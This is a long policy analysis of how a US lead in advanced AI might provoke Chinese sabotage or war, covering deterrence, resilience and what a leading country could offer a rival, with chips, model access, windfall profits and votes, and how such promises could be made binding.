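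Of these four beliefs, the belief in explosive growth gives the weakest reason for war. Fearon points out that the American economy is already far larger than North Korea's, yet the United States can't safely invade North Korea or make it give up its nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might hate to see their country become relatively poor, but their missiles would still protect it.

A belief in decisive military power is more dangerous, even if it is false. If Chinese leaders thought that American AI was about to disable their missiles, they might attack even if Fearon is right that it couldn't. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to oversell what AGI will do for its armed forces. American companies have a strong incentive to oversell it, because bold predictions attract investors.

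Experts disagree most about how quickly change will come. Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and earlier in some fields than in others. Even brilliant discoveries have to be tested, and new weapons have to be manufactured. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks the strategic situation could change within weeks or months. Software has been changing that fast, but the weapons that would threaten China would probably appear more gradually, closer to the pace Mazarr expects.

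Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect the major powers to reach each AI milestone so close together that none could reshape the world before the others caught up. The present American lead of three to seven months fits this view. But a lead-then-share strategy aims to lengthen that lead. If it succeeded, Chinese leaders would find a lasting American advantage more plausible, and such an advantage is one of the conditions for preventive war.

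Chinese leaders don't seem to hold these beliefs yet. According to Mazarr, most reports agree that Chinese experts don't see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching. They view the competition as gradual, and care about spreading AI through the economy as well as having the best model. Their view could change if American systems did something spectacular. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants considered what would happen if China reached AGI before any American company. The participants differed in how seriously they took options that could destabilise relations, depending on how large and lasting they thought the first country's advantage would be. If China fell behind, its officials would have to make the same judgement, probably with poor information.

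Burdette and Demelash also find that a country trying to keep a monopoly on AGI is more likely to launch a preventive attack than one trying to prevent a monopoly. The revised version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion from three scenarios. A plausible reason is that a country with AGI would know how valuable AGI was and might have better weapons and defences, while a country without it would have to guess at its value. So in a lead-then-share strategy, the leader might be the one to strike. A leader that valued its lead as bargaining power would be tempted to sabotage Chinese data centres whenever China was about to catch up.

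The history of nuclear weapons is somewhat reassuring. The United States had a monopoly on them from 1945 to 1949 and didn't attack the Soviet Union to keep it, although some prominent people urged it to. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 and decided against it. Governments have been more willing to attack weaker countries. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons, as China or the United States could today.

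### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some people think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who had taken out the "AI War" advertisement two months earlier, proposed mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

Suppose the United States is close to building superintelligence. If it keeps control of the system, it can dominate China. If it loses control, the system may threaten everyone. China is in danger either way, so it threatens to disable the project, first by secretly corrupting training runs and then, if necessary, by damaging data centres. The United States makes the same threat to China. Neither country then has much reason to bid for dominance, because the other would disable its project before it succeeded.

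The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without suffering devastating retaliation. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, a stable version would need clear rules on escalation, openness about AI infrastructure, and data centres built away from cities, so that an attack on a data centre would kill fewer people.

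If this deterrence worked, a lead-then-share strategy could not reach its later stages in the form Aschenbrenner imagines. The United States could have a modest lead, but China would sabotage its projects before the lead became decisive. The two countries would have to develop advanced AI slowly and more or less together, and watch each other closely.

Critics object first that nobody knows what would trigger an attack. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. But a country can approach superintelligence by adding a few more chips each month, and no particular month stands out as a red line. *Refining MAIM*, by the technical governance team at MIRI, an institute that studies AI risk, concludes that the MAIM proposal in its current form doesn't meet the standard conditions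 for stable deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat.

Delaney, who collects the arguments on both sides, replies that Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but would probably behave more aggressively if it were sure that none would. China could also start with small cyberattacks, which would show the United States roughly what China wouldn't tolerate while there was still time to negotiate. This is a fair answer, but the first few attacks would have to happen before the deterrent became clear, and American officials might mistake them for the start of a larger attack.

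The second objection, raised by Mazarr, is that neither country could probably know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. Satellites can find a data centre but can't show which algorithms run in it. Chinese spies inside a leading American company could learn much more, and Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, thinks a few would be enough to give China a decent picture. Even with good spies, China would still have to predict what an unprecedented system could do. Many influential people in China doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence, so they might see all the evidence and still not react.

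Mazarr also thinks the threat isn't credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The United States could make its sites still harder to hit by moving them underground or by spreading a training run over many places. Defenders of MAIM reply that AI computing is currently very concentrated, and that moving or burying it would slow the United States down, which could let China catch up. This reply is fairly strong for now, but it will weaken if companies learn to train models well across many distant sites.

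The most serious objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Mazarr argues that nuclear peace lasted because neither side could gain by striking first. Under MAIM, each side promises to strike first if it gets worried enough. The leading side knows it will be safe if it finishes before its rival strikes, so it has good reason to hurry and to hide its work.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to such critics that no superpower would sit passively while its rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. They think capable countries will probably threaten sabotage whatever anyone recommends, so it is better to add measures that make the situation stable. If they are right about how countries will behave, much of the danger Mazarr objects to would exist without MAIM. If they are wrong, a government that adopted MAIM as its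 official policy might create that danger.

### A one-in-four chance

Delaney estimates how likely countries are to behave this way by dividing the question into three. The first is whether China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, meaning that the Communist Party falls or China stops being a great power. Delaney puts this at about 70%. The second is whether China would then do enough damage to delay American AI by at least six months, which Delaney puts at about 60%. The third is whether the United States would back down to avoid a world war, also about 60%. Multiplying the three gives about 25%.

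The same numbers also give the chances of the other outcomes.

| Outcome | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| China doesn't expect to lose almost all its power | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects it but doesn't cause a six-month delay | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |
| China causes the delay and the United States doesn't back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |

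On these figures, there is a 42% chance that China sabotages American AI seriously enough to delay it by six months. In two-fifths of those cases, the United States carries on and risks a much larger conflict. Burdette and Demelash's low estimate is for war, and a long campaign of hacking and arson could cause the delay without starting a war, so the two analyses don't necessarily contradict each other.

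Delaney's first figure depends heavily on whether superintelligence would give the United States a decisive strategic advantage. Delaney thinks such an advantage is more than 50% likely if one country builds superintelligence alone. A reader who had studied the question replied that it was less than 10% likely, and that most governments would be sceptical too. Another reader expected superintelligence to look mostly like a harmless commercial product, with its military uses growing so slowly that no government would see a reason to attack. If those readers are right about how governments will react, the chance of serious sabotage is far below 42%.

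The second figure could change suddenly. China has never attacked an American civilian project with missiles, and doing so would be a huge break with normal behaviour. But if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan, an attack on a data centre in Texas would seem much less outlandish.

A six-month delay would wipe out most of the current American lead if China kept developing its own AI. Delaney doubts that China would do that, because sabotaging American AI while racing ahead with its own would probably provoke the United States to escalate. If China were frightened enough to attack, it might also agree to limit its own AI in return for American limits. So sabotage could lead to a settlement, though on more equal terms than the United States had planned, and after both countries had taken a serious risk of war.

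### Whether a faster race would be safer

If uncertainty causes much of the danger, getting through the uncertain period quickly might help. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues for this in the Perry World House and RAND collection. She thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when governments don't know what their rivals can do and tend to assume the worst. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

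Kreps doesn't recommend a secret sprint to AGI. She assumes that governments could see each other's test results and roughly how much compute each was using. Once AGI arrived, leaders could use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or a troop movement. If both sides used similar simulations, they would be less likely to misread each other.

Brundage takes the opposite view, that speed itself causes crises. The United States and the Soviet Union had many years to work out how deterrence functioned and to set up ways of talking to each other, but governments may have only months to do the same with AI. He also fears a "flash war", in which automated weapons react to each other faster than people can step in.

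The disagreement is about both how long the danger lasts and how high the risk is each year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a disastrous misjudgement is 3% a year. Over 20 years the total risk is about 46%. If racing cut the period to five years, the total would fall to 14% at the same yearly risk, but it would be back at 46% if racing also raised the yearly risk to about 11.5%. So in this example Kreps is right unless racing makes each year almost four times as dangerous.

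Kreps assumed that AGI was 15–30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do nearly all economically valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people. Progress since then has been much closer to Brundage's forecast. If the uncertain period will be short anyway, racing can't shorten it by much, and the danger it adds is harder to justify.

Fearon, writing in the same collection, disagrees with Kreps's hope that AGI could help prevent crises. Fearon argues that even a superintelligence couldn't reliably predict whether a war would turn nuclear, because the outcome depends on too many small and invisible events. Nobody could properly test its forecasts either, because there are so few such wars. Kreps's case for openness doesn't depend on those forecasts and is the more useful half of her argument, but countries in a race have strong reasons to keep their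 results secret.

### Riding out the danger

RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller have proposed a strategy, called Rideout, to make sabotage less worthwhile, whoever is ahead. They draw on the Cold War, when the nuclear rivalry became more stable once each side had forces that could survive an attack, because neither had to fire in a panic. They want the American AI industry to be similarly able to absorb attacks and keep working. They also want the United States to develop defences against AI-enabled weapons as those weapons change, so that a rival's sudden advance wouldn't force it into a desperate decision.

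Mazarr suggests a similar approach he calls "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Mazarr thinks they trust each other too little to rely on the promise alone, so each would also hide, disperse and harden its data centres, keep copies of essential systems, and try to learn as much as possible about the other's progress. The United States would also keep investing in AI so that it never fell far behind.

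These measures are expensive, and a country has to pay for most of them before it knows whether anyone will attack. They may also leave gaps. A company could bury its data centre and still lose months if saboteurs destroyed the transformers that supplied its electricity. Because private companies own most of the American AI industry, the US government would have to persuade or force them to accept slower and more costly designs.

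The plans suit a close race, but they have a drawback for a leader that wants a settlement. China's ability to damage American AI is one of the few ways it could punish the United States for breaking a promise. Making American data centres almost invulnerable would protect them from attack, but it would also give China less reason to trust any offer to share. Mueller writes that a country can't have the most protection and also be vulnerable enough to reassure its rival.

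### Secrecy, reassurance and the timing of an offer

Secrecy involves the same trade-off. A leader with excellent security is harder to steal from or sabotage, and its rival may not notice in time that the lead is becoming decisive. But a government that can't see what is happening in American data centres may assume the worst, and it may choose a more violent attack if milder ones no longer work. Delaney therefore suggests that anyone who favours MAIM over an American race should not want the highest level of computer security, because China could then watch American projects and, if necessary, disrupt them with hackers instead of missiles.

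Deliberately weak security would be dangerous if criminals or terrorists could exploit it too, and it would let China steal models it was meant only to monitor. A better way for a leader to be open is to publish test results, announce important new models in advance, and invite foreign researchers to visit, as Brundage recommends. Some protective measures, such as spare equipment and better ways of tracing cyberattacks, also do little harm to reassurance because they make the leader safer without threatening anyone.

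The rival may still misread the signals. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was showing restraint, while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. If the United States moved its best models to a military base to protect them from thieves, China might think it was preparing to use them as weapons. Regular contact could help. AI was among the topics for Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026, according to *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026). The new channel for AI incidents could let either side ask whether a data centre failure was an accident or an attack.

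Openness works best when the information shared is fairly reassuring. As Delaney warns, a country that learns more about its rival's AI may become more frightened. Chinese officials might relax if the United States let them see that its lead was seven months and mostly in software. But if the United States waited to share this information until its systems could threaten Chinese missiles, what they learned could convince them to strike.

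If China trusts American promises less as the lead grows, the United States has a strong reason to make an offer early, even a modest one. Suppose sabotage would be worth 15 to China after allowing for American retaliation, and China gets nothing if the United States breaks its promise. If the United States offers 30 early and China thinks it is 80% likely to honour the offer, the expected value to China is 0.8 × 30 = 24, so China prefers the offer to sabotage. If the United States waits until its lead is nearly decisive and offers 60, but China sees only a 20% chance that it will keep its word, the expected value is 0.2 × 60 = 12, so China would turn the offer down and choose sabotage.

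Aschenbrenner's offer to a beaten rival would be closer to the second of these. Better American defences might prevent an attack by making it pointless, but they wouldn't make the offer easier to believe.

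## What an AI leader could offer

In the bargaining examples so far, the leader's offer has been only a number, and the published plans are hardly more specific. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), divides what a leader could share into resources for building AI (such as chips, data and skilled people), access to finished AI systems, and profits. The report is mainly about poorer countries, but a leader bargaining with a rival might also offer decision rights, defensive technology or promises not to attack.

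An offer's value depends on what the recipient could get without it. Dennis and colleagues warn that benefit-sharing may be redundant if AI spreads through the market anyway. It also matters what the leader gives up by making the offer, whether the leader can take it back, and whether it shifts the balance of power.

### Access to models

A leader can share a general model or a narrow one, such as a system for reading medical scans. It can share its current model or one from a generation or two ago. It can let people download the weights, or it can run the model on its own servers, where it can monitor how people use the model and limit how fast it runs and how many copies run.

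These choices can make an offer almost harmless but also almost worthless. OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell their services in China, so access to their models would be new there. But Chinese companies can already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about three months behind the best public American models, so an American model from six months ago would be worse for most purposes. Kenyan companies can download Kimi too, but few have the chips to run it, so a cheap hosted service would still be useful to them.

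Hosted access to a current model would be worth more to China than the three-month gap suggests, because the model would run on American chips. Moonshot had to turn away subscribers in July because it lacked computing power. The limit on how many copies China could run would therefore matter a great deal, since a few hundred could help Chinese universities with cancer research, while a million could do AI research for Moonshot.

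Hosting uses the leader's chips and exposes its model to distillation, but the leader can switch the service off within hours, as Anthropic had to in June. The recipient's questions also show the leader what the recipient is working on. A Chinese drug company might accept that, but a Chinese ministry probably wouldn't. Both would prefer the weights, which they could keep and run in private. If the leader released the weights of its best model, it would lose most of its lead in models, though not its lead in chips, and anyone who had the weights could remove the safeguards.

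In the poorest countries the main obstacles are price and infrastructure. Dennis and colleagues calculate that a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription cost at least 20% of average income in low-income countries in January 2025. About a third of the world's people had no reliable internet access. Some governments might reasonably prefer cables and power stations to a better model.

### Chips, sold or rented

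Chips are more flexible than model access because the recipient can use them to train its own models or run anyone else's. They also shift power more directly, and American policy on selling them to China has changed repeatedly.

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. It reversed the decision three months later (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). After meeting Xi Jinping that autumn, Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much more powerful chip. The government eased its licensing rules in January 2026. Nvidia had to ship the chips from Taiwan to China through the United States and pay a 25% tariff on them.

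Few of the chips reached their customers. In July, an American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). In August, Beijing began letting some in, but most of each company's allowance reportedly had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan (2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*). On 17 November, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping H200s to China and gave no reason.

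An H200 has more memory than an H100 but calculates about as fast, so the chips in Hong Kong had roughly seven times the estimated computing power of the Horinger data centre. Beijing was holding back a very large increase in China's compute. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher cited in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), thinks Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better American ones.

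China might still accept chips as part of a settlement. Washington had changed its policy so often that nobody could count on the supply, and a supply guaranteed for ten years might be more attractive. The H200 sales also didn't test whether China would accept limits on its AI in exchange for chips, because Washington asked for a tariff instead. The most attractive offer would probably be the equipment to make advanced chips, which would end China's dependence on Nvidia but also much of the American advantage.

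Renting chips to China suits a lead-then-share strategy better than selling them, because a cloud provider can reduce or stop a rental at any time, while a chip that China has bought will work for years whatever the United States does. But only the data centre's operator can cut off a rental, and Chinese companies were renting restricted chips in South-East Asia from businesses that the United States didn't control.

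On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict this (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule covers customers whose headquarters or parent company is in an arms-embargoed country, including China. For some kinds of access, it sets a threshold of 12 million units of processing performance, about what 760 H100s provide. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the next day (EconoTimes 2026, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*).

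The threat suggests that Beijing values rented American chips, even though it blocked most of the ones its companies could have bought. The new rule therefore gives Washington something to trade. Washington could let Chinese companies rent chips again, in data centres that American officials monitor, if China limited its largest training runs.

### A share of the money

Money is the most flexible benefit, since a country can spend it on AI or anything else. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) sets out the best-known plan for sharing it. Before any of them had a serious prospect of earning extreme profits, AI companies would promise to give away a share of any such profits. That share would rise in brackets based on a company's profit as a percentage of world output.

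Suppose a company earns $5 trillion in a year when world output is $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars.

| Profit as a share of world output | Share the company gives away | Profit in this bracket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Over 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

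The company pays about $488 billion and keeps about 90% of its profit. World output is now around $120 trillion, so a company would owe nothing until it earned about $120 billion a year, roughly what the most profitable technology companies earn today.

The promise to share is cheap to make early. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that its expected cost, in today's terms, is about $650 million for a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060. This is a good reason to ask companies to sign before anyone knows which one will win.

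The payment is a small inducement to a rival, though. Divided equally among everyone alive today, $488 billion is about $60 each. That would make a real difference to a family in Malawi, but China's whole population would get about $83 billion, well under 1% of China's current GDP.

Much larger transfers could make rivals less eager to race, as Abraham and colleagues' model showed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that splitting the prize equally would remove the reason to deploy AGI too early, and suggests a windfall clause as one way to share it. But the clause O'Keefe and colleagues wrote gives away about a tenth of the profit in this example, and that share goes to humanity in general instead of to the runner-up.

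No AI company seems to have signed the clause. OpenAI came closest, with a cap on investors' returns that would have sent any excess to its nonprofit parent. Dennis and colleagues found no other company in the AI supply chain whose structure required it to distribute profits above a threshold. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025, and the nonprofit received about a quarter of the shares instead. In July 2026, *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* still described the Windfall Trust, a fund to benefit all living people, as a proposal.

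Governments could also reduce what reached people abroad. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest releasing companies from their pledge if the pledge and their taxes together became too heavy. A government could then tax the windfall and spend it at home. Most rich countries already give less foreign aid than the United Nations' target of 0.7% of national income, which only five of 31 exceeded in 2023.

### A seat, a vote or a veto

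The leader could also share decisions, such as which models to train and which military uses to allow. A non-voting seat on the body that makes these decisions would let another country hear the plans and argue about them. A Chinese official in the room, for example, might learn about a dangerous model months before its release. But the leader could still ignore every objection, so sharing power would require giving the other country a vote or a veto, which can change what the leader does.

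A vote shares power only if it can affect the result, and that depends as much on the threshold for decisions as on the number of votes, as it did at Intelsat. Suppose the United States has 51% of the votes on an AI council, its allies have 29% and China has 20%. If a simple majority is enough, the United States decides alone, and China's votes give it no more power than a non-voting seat would. If decisions need two-thirds, China's votes matter only when the allies are divided. If they need more than 80%, China has a veto.

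China has already experienced this at the International Monetary Fund, where major decisions need 85% of the votes. The United States has about 16.5%, enough to block them alone, while China has about 6%. Members agreed in 2010 to raise China's share from an even lower level, but the US Congress didn't approve the change until December 2015. By then China had led the creation of its own development bank. Congress might be just as slow to approve giving China votes on American AI.

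A veto would take away the leader's freedom to act quickly. If an American model needed an urgent repair, China could delay the repair to win a concession on something else. A narrow veto would avoid most of this problem. China could have the right to block training runs above a certain size, or any plan to let AI launch nuclear weapons, but no say over ordinary products.

### Safety research and defensive technology

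A leader may gain by giving away safety technology even if it gets nothing in return. If a Chinese company lost control of an AI system, Americans could suffer too. Dennis and colleagues point out that the United States already shares satellite-tracking data with China to prevent collisions in orbit. But this shared interest in safety also makes safety technology a weak bargaining tool, because China has little reason to make concessions for something the United States would want it to have anyway.

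The recipient may also distrust the technology it is offered. After 2001 the United States helped Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons. The New York Times reported in 2007 that American officials had considered sharing the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use, but decided against it. Pakistani officials suspected that American technology in their warheads might contain a secret kill switch.

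Some safety research also makes AI more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. Safety researchers did much of the early work on this method, which later helped turn language models into products such as ChatGPT.

Better control can also encourage people to take more risks. Suppose a Chinese company runs ten powerful systems, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster, for a total risk of about 10%. If an American method halves the risk from each system, and the company then feels safe enough to run 30 of them, the total rises to about 14%. So the leader would do best to pair the safety methods it shares with an agreement on how the recipient will use them.

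Defence is especially hard to separate from attack in cybersecurity, because a model that finds a software flaw for an engineer to repair can find the same flaw for a thief. Anthropic has dealt with this by choosing who gets the model. Under Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, it gave Mythos to organisations that maintain important software, including launch partners Apple, Google and Microsoft. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply to use it. Everyone else got the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, under the name Fable 5.2.

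Finding software flaws has gone faster than repairing them. A critical review of Anthropic's public ledger by the security firm VulnCheck, reported by Infosecurity Magazine in November, counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Sharing finished repairs with a rival government carries much less risk than sharing details of the unrepaired flaws, which could give that government thousands of ways to attack Anthropic's own customers.

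The trade that China Books Review proposed, in which Anthropic's engineers would check Chinese companies' code, has the opposite problem. The Americans would learn about each flaw before the Chinese did. A bank might accept this for its payment software, but the Chinese army wouldn't accept it for any of its software.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first. The Record reported that the United States had also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was valid. In their public statement, the companies didn't name the algorithms or explain the methods, but they said the weaknesses don't affect the newer American standards meant to withstand quantum computers.

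The US government knew first, a close ally learned enough to confirm the discovery, and everyone else, apparently including China, got a warning. The warning is useful because a bank in Shanghai or São Paulo can now hurry to change its encryption. The methods would be far more valuable, since whoever had them might be able to read other people's secrets until those people changed their encryption.

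Sharing the full findings with China would therefore deprive American intelligence agencies of an opportunity, though perhaps a brief one if Chinese models could soon find the same weaknesses. It would also be an unusually credible gift, because Chinese mathematicians could check a mathematical result for themselves, whereas Pakistan might never have been sure that an American lock had no hidden switch.

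### Promises of security

A rival that fears domination may care more about its own survival than about medicine or money. The United States could promise not to attack China, disable its nuclear forces or try to overthrow the Communist Party. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a dominant United States might share some benefits with competitors partly to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests would be safe.

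Such promises need careful definitions. In 1962 President Kennedy said the United States wouldn't invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles. The United States never invaded, but for several years the CIA continued to support sabotage and plots to kill Fidel Castro. China would want to know whether non-interference ruled out hacking, help for dissidents, or Amodei's plan to get uncensored information to its citizens.

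The United States gives up little by promising not to attack if it has no plan to attack. But such a promise may harm other people. For example, if China asked for a promise about Taiwan, the Taiwanese could lose protection in a bargain they had no part in.

An AI leader could offer to limit what it builds. This can shift power, whereas a promise alone doesn't, and the leader can break it. For example, if the United States agreed not to develop AI systems for tracking Chinese missile submarines, and China could verify that it was complying, China's deterrent would be safer even under a hostile US president.

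### The offers compared

The table compares the offers for a rival in China's position.

| Offer | Worth to the rival | Cost to the leader | Can the leader withdraw it? | Does it shift power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older or narrow model, hosted | Low | Low | Yes, at once | Very little |
| Current general model, hosted | High if it includes many copies | Chips and a risk of distillation | Yes, at once | Yes, at high volume |
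| Weights of the current model | High | Most of its lead in models | No | Yes |
| Chips, sold | High if the supply is reliable | Part of its lead in compute | Only future deliveries | Yes |
| Chips, rented | Moderate to high | Use of the chips | Yes, if it controls the data centre | Yes, while the rental lasts |
| Share of revenue | Depends on the amount | Money | Only future payments | Only if very large |
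| Seat | Low | Some secrecy | Yes | No |
| Decisive vote or veto | High | Freedom to act | Only by changing or breaking the rules | Yes |
| Safety methods and software repairs | Moderate | Low | No | Usually little |
| Security assurances | High if believed | Low, except to third parties | Yes, by breaking its word | Only if they limit what the leader builds |

### Chips for Peace

A leader would probably combine several of these offers. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a package whose parts make each other easier to accept. Members would regulate their own frontier AI under common safety standards. The countries that gain most from AI would share the benefits, especially with poorer members. All members would help keep dangerous AI, and the chips to build it, away from countries outside the agreement.

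The benefits compensate members for the burden of regulation, and the controls on chips stop outsiders from gaining by ignoring the rules. A member that broke them could lose access to advanced chips and models. O'Keefe thinks this threat would be powerful because the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90% of the chip supply chain's value.

Recipients would have a large say in what they receive. O'Keefe's list of possible benefits includes subsidised access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing power reserved for running them, training for local experts, and cash. He adds the condition that a country shouldn't be able to leave the agreement and keep shared assets such as chips and weights. But he also wants the benefits to empower recipients, and a country that would lose its benefits by leaving remains dependent. He recognises that the plan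 may fail unless someone finds a way to meet both aims.

O'Keefe leaves open whether China could join. He expects the agreement to be much weaker if China stays out and succeeds in making its own advanced chips. China hasn't done so yet, but its companies have stayed close to the frontier anyway, which suggests that exclusion from the best chips is a weaker threat than he hoped. His package looks better suited to Brazil or Indonesia than to China.

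### Which offer suits which country

American export policy has already sorted countries in roughly this way. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that divided countries into close allies, arms-embargoed countries such as China, and a large group in between, as the Carnegie Endowment explained. Close allies faced almost no restrictions on advanced chips. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May 2025, but a leader planning what to offer would need similar categories.

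The United States can safely offer a lot to an ally such as the Netherlands or Japan. Such an ally is unlikely to use American chips against the United States, which needs its help to control chipmaking equipment. The United States could reasonably offer current models, chips and real votes. After the June cut-off, allies might value a guarantee of continued access more than better terms.

For a country with no frontier AI, cheap hosted models, money and infrastructure may be enough. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends offering such countries useful AI applications, partly so that they feel less need for their own frontier computing power. Offering chips could have the opposite effect. Dennis and colleagues cite models of competition in which a country that is behind joins a race it would otherwise have avoided, because shared technology gives it a good enough chance of winning.

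Some countries in the middle group are rich enough to demand more. CNAS supports building secure data centres with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but with safeguards to stop those countries from overtaking the United States in compute.

A rival is much harder to satisfy. Any offer large enough to persuade China to hold back may also help it compete. Suppose, with invented numbers, that competing is worth 50 to China. A package of narrow models, safety methods, a modest share of revenue and a promise of non-interference is worth only 30, partly because China doubts the promise. The United States could add chips or a veto, each worth 25 to China while the deal lasts, and either would bring the offer to 55. But if China can keep the chips after breaking the deal, they also raise the value of competing, say to 60, which is more than the offer.

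| What the United States offers | Value of the deal to China | Value of competing instead | China's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safe package | 30 | 50 | Compete |
| The safe package and chips that China keeps | 55 | 60 | Take the chips and compete |
| The safe package and a veto that ends with the deal | 55 | 50 | Accept |

The best inducements for a rival are therefore those that lose their value when the deal ends. Rented chips and a veto over American training runs both fit this description. But the United States would find the veto very hard to accept, and it could switch off the rented chips once it no longer needed China's cooperation.

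## Ways to make the promise binding

If the United States could switch off China's rented chips once it no longer needed China's cooperation, China would want protection that would still work at that point. Most methods governments use to make promises believable would stop working once one side had a decisive strategic advantage. A few might still work, either because the leading side had already given something up or because engineers had built limits into the machines.

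### Devices that need someone to enforce them

| Device | What it relies on | What a decisive advantage does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Other members can stop keeping their side | The leader no longer needs anything they would withhold |
| Reputation | The leader needs partners for future deals | It can manage without partners |
| Sanctions, or a deposit the leader would lose | Others control something the leader values | It can replace the thing or seize it |
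| Monitoring alone | Someone acts on what the inspectors find | Nobody can act without being crushed |

These devices can still sustain a deal through its early years, while both sides can hurt each other. Even then, monitoring achieves little unless somebody responds to violations. In 1936 German troops openly entered the Rhineland, which two treaties had demilitarised, and neither France nor Britain used force to remove them.

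### Ikenberry's case for self-restraint

The political scientist G. John Ikenberry made the best-known argument that a dominant country might bind itself willingly. *After Victory* (2001) compares the settlements that followed major wars, including those in 1815, 1919 and 1945. The winner can dominate the other countries, leave them to themselves, or build institutions that limit everyone's power, including its own. Ikenberry argues that the last choice can serve the winner best, because its advantage will shrink over time and forcing others to obey takes a lot of resources. The winner gives weaker countries a say in its decisions and some protection from domination, and in return they accept rules that will still favour the winner after it has declined.

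The United States did this after 1945 through NATO and the new economic institutions. Ikenberry thinks democracies are better at it because foreigners can follow their debates, lobby their officials and see policy changes coming. He also argues that a bigger advantage allows more ambitious institutions, since the winner has more to offer and its partners need more reassurance. That is encouraging for a lead-then-share strategy because it means a large lead doesn't by itself rule out a bargain.

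But the argument only works if other countries can still bind the leader. In 1945 the United States had an enormous economy and the only atomic bombs, yet it wanted European bases, soldiers and markets for its contest with the Soviet Union, and leaving its own institutions would have put these at risk. A country with a decisive strategic advantage would risk much less by leaving. If it also expected the advantage to be permanent, like the "eternal 1991" that Amodei hoped for, it would see no future decline to insure against. AI policing could also make it cheap to enforce obedience. Ikenberry's reasons for self-restraint are therefore strongest while the leader still expects to need other countries' help.

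### What has happened to earlier promises

Anthropic's safety policy used to require it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The company dropped this commitment in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company couldn't meet the strictest requirements alone. As an example, it cited RAND's view that protection against the most capable state hackers isn't currently possible.

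The promise was always weaker than it looked. GovAI researchers Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version allowed exceptions only in an extreme emergency, but the second let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Many people thought the commitment was binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them. Williams and Freund understand why some people now trust the company less. They still prefer an open change to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't have kept, and they note that the change didn't weaken any existing safeguards.

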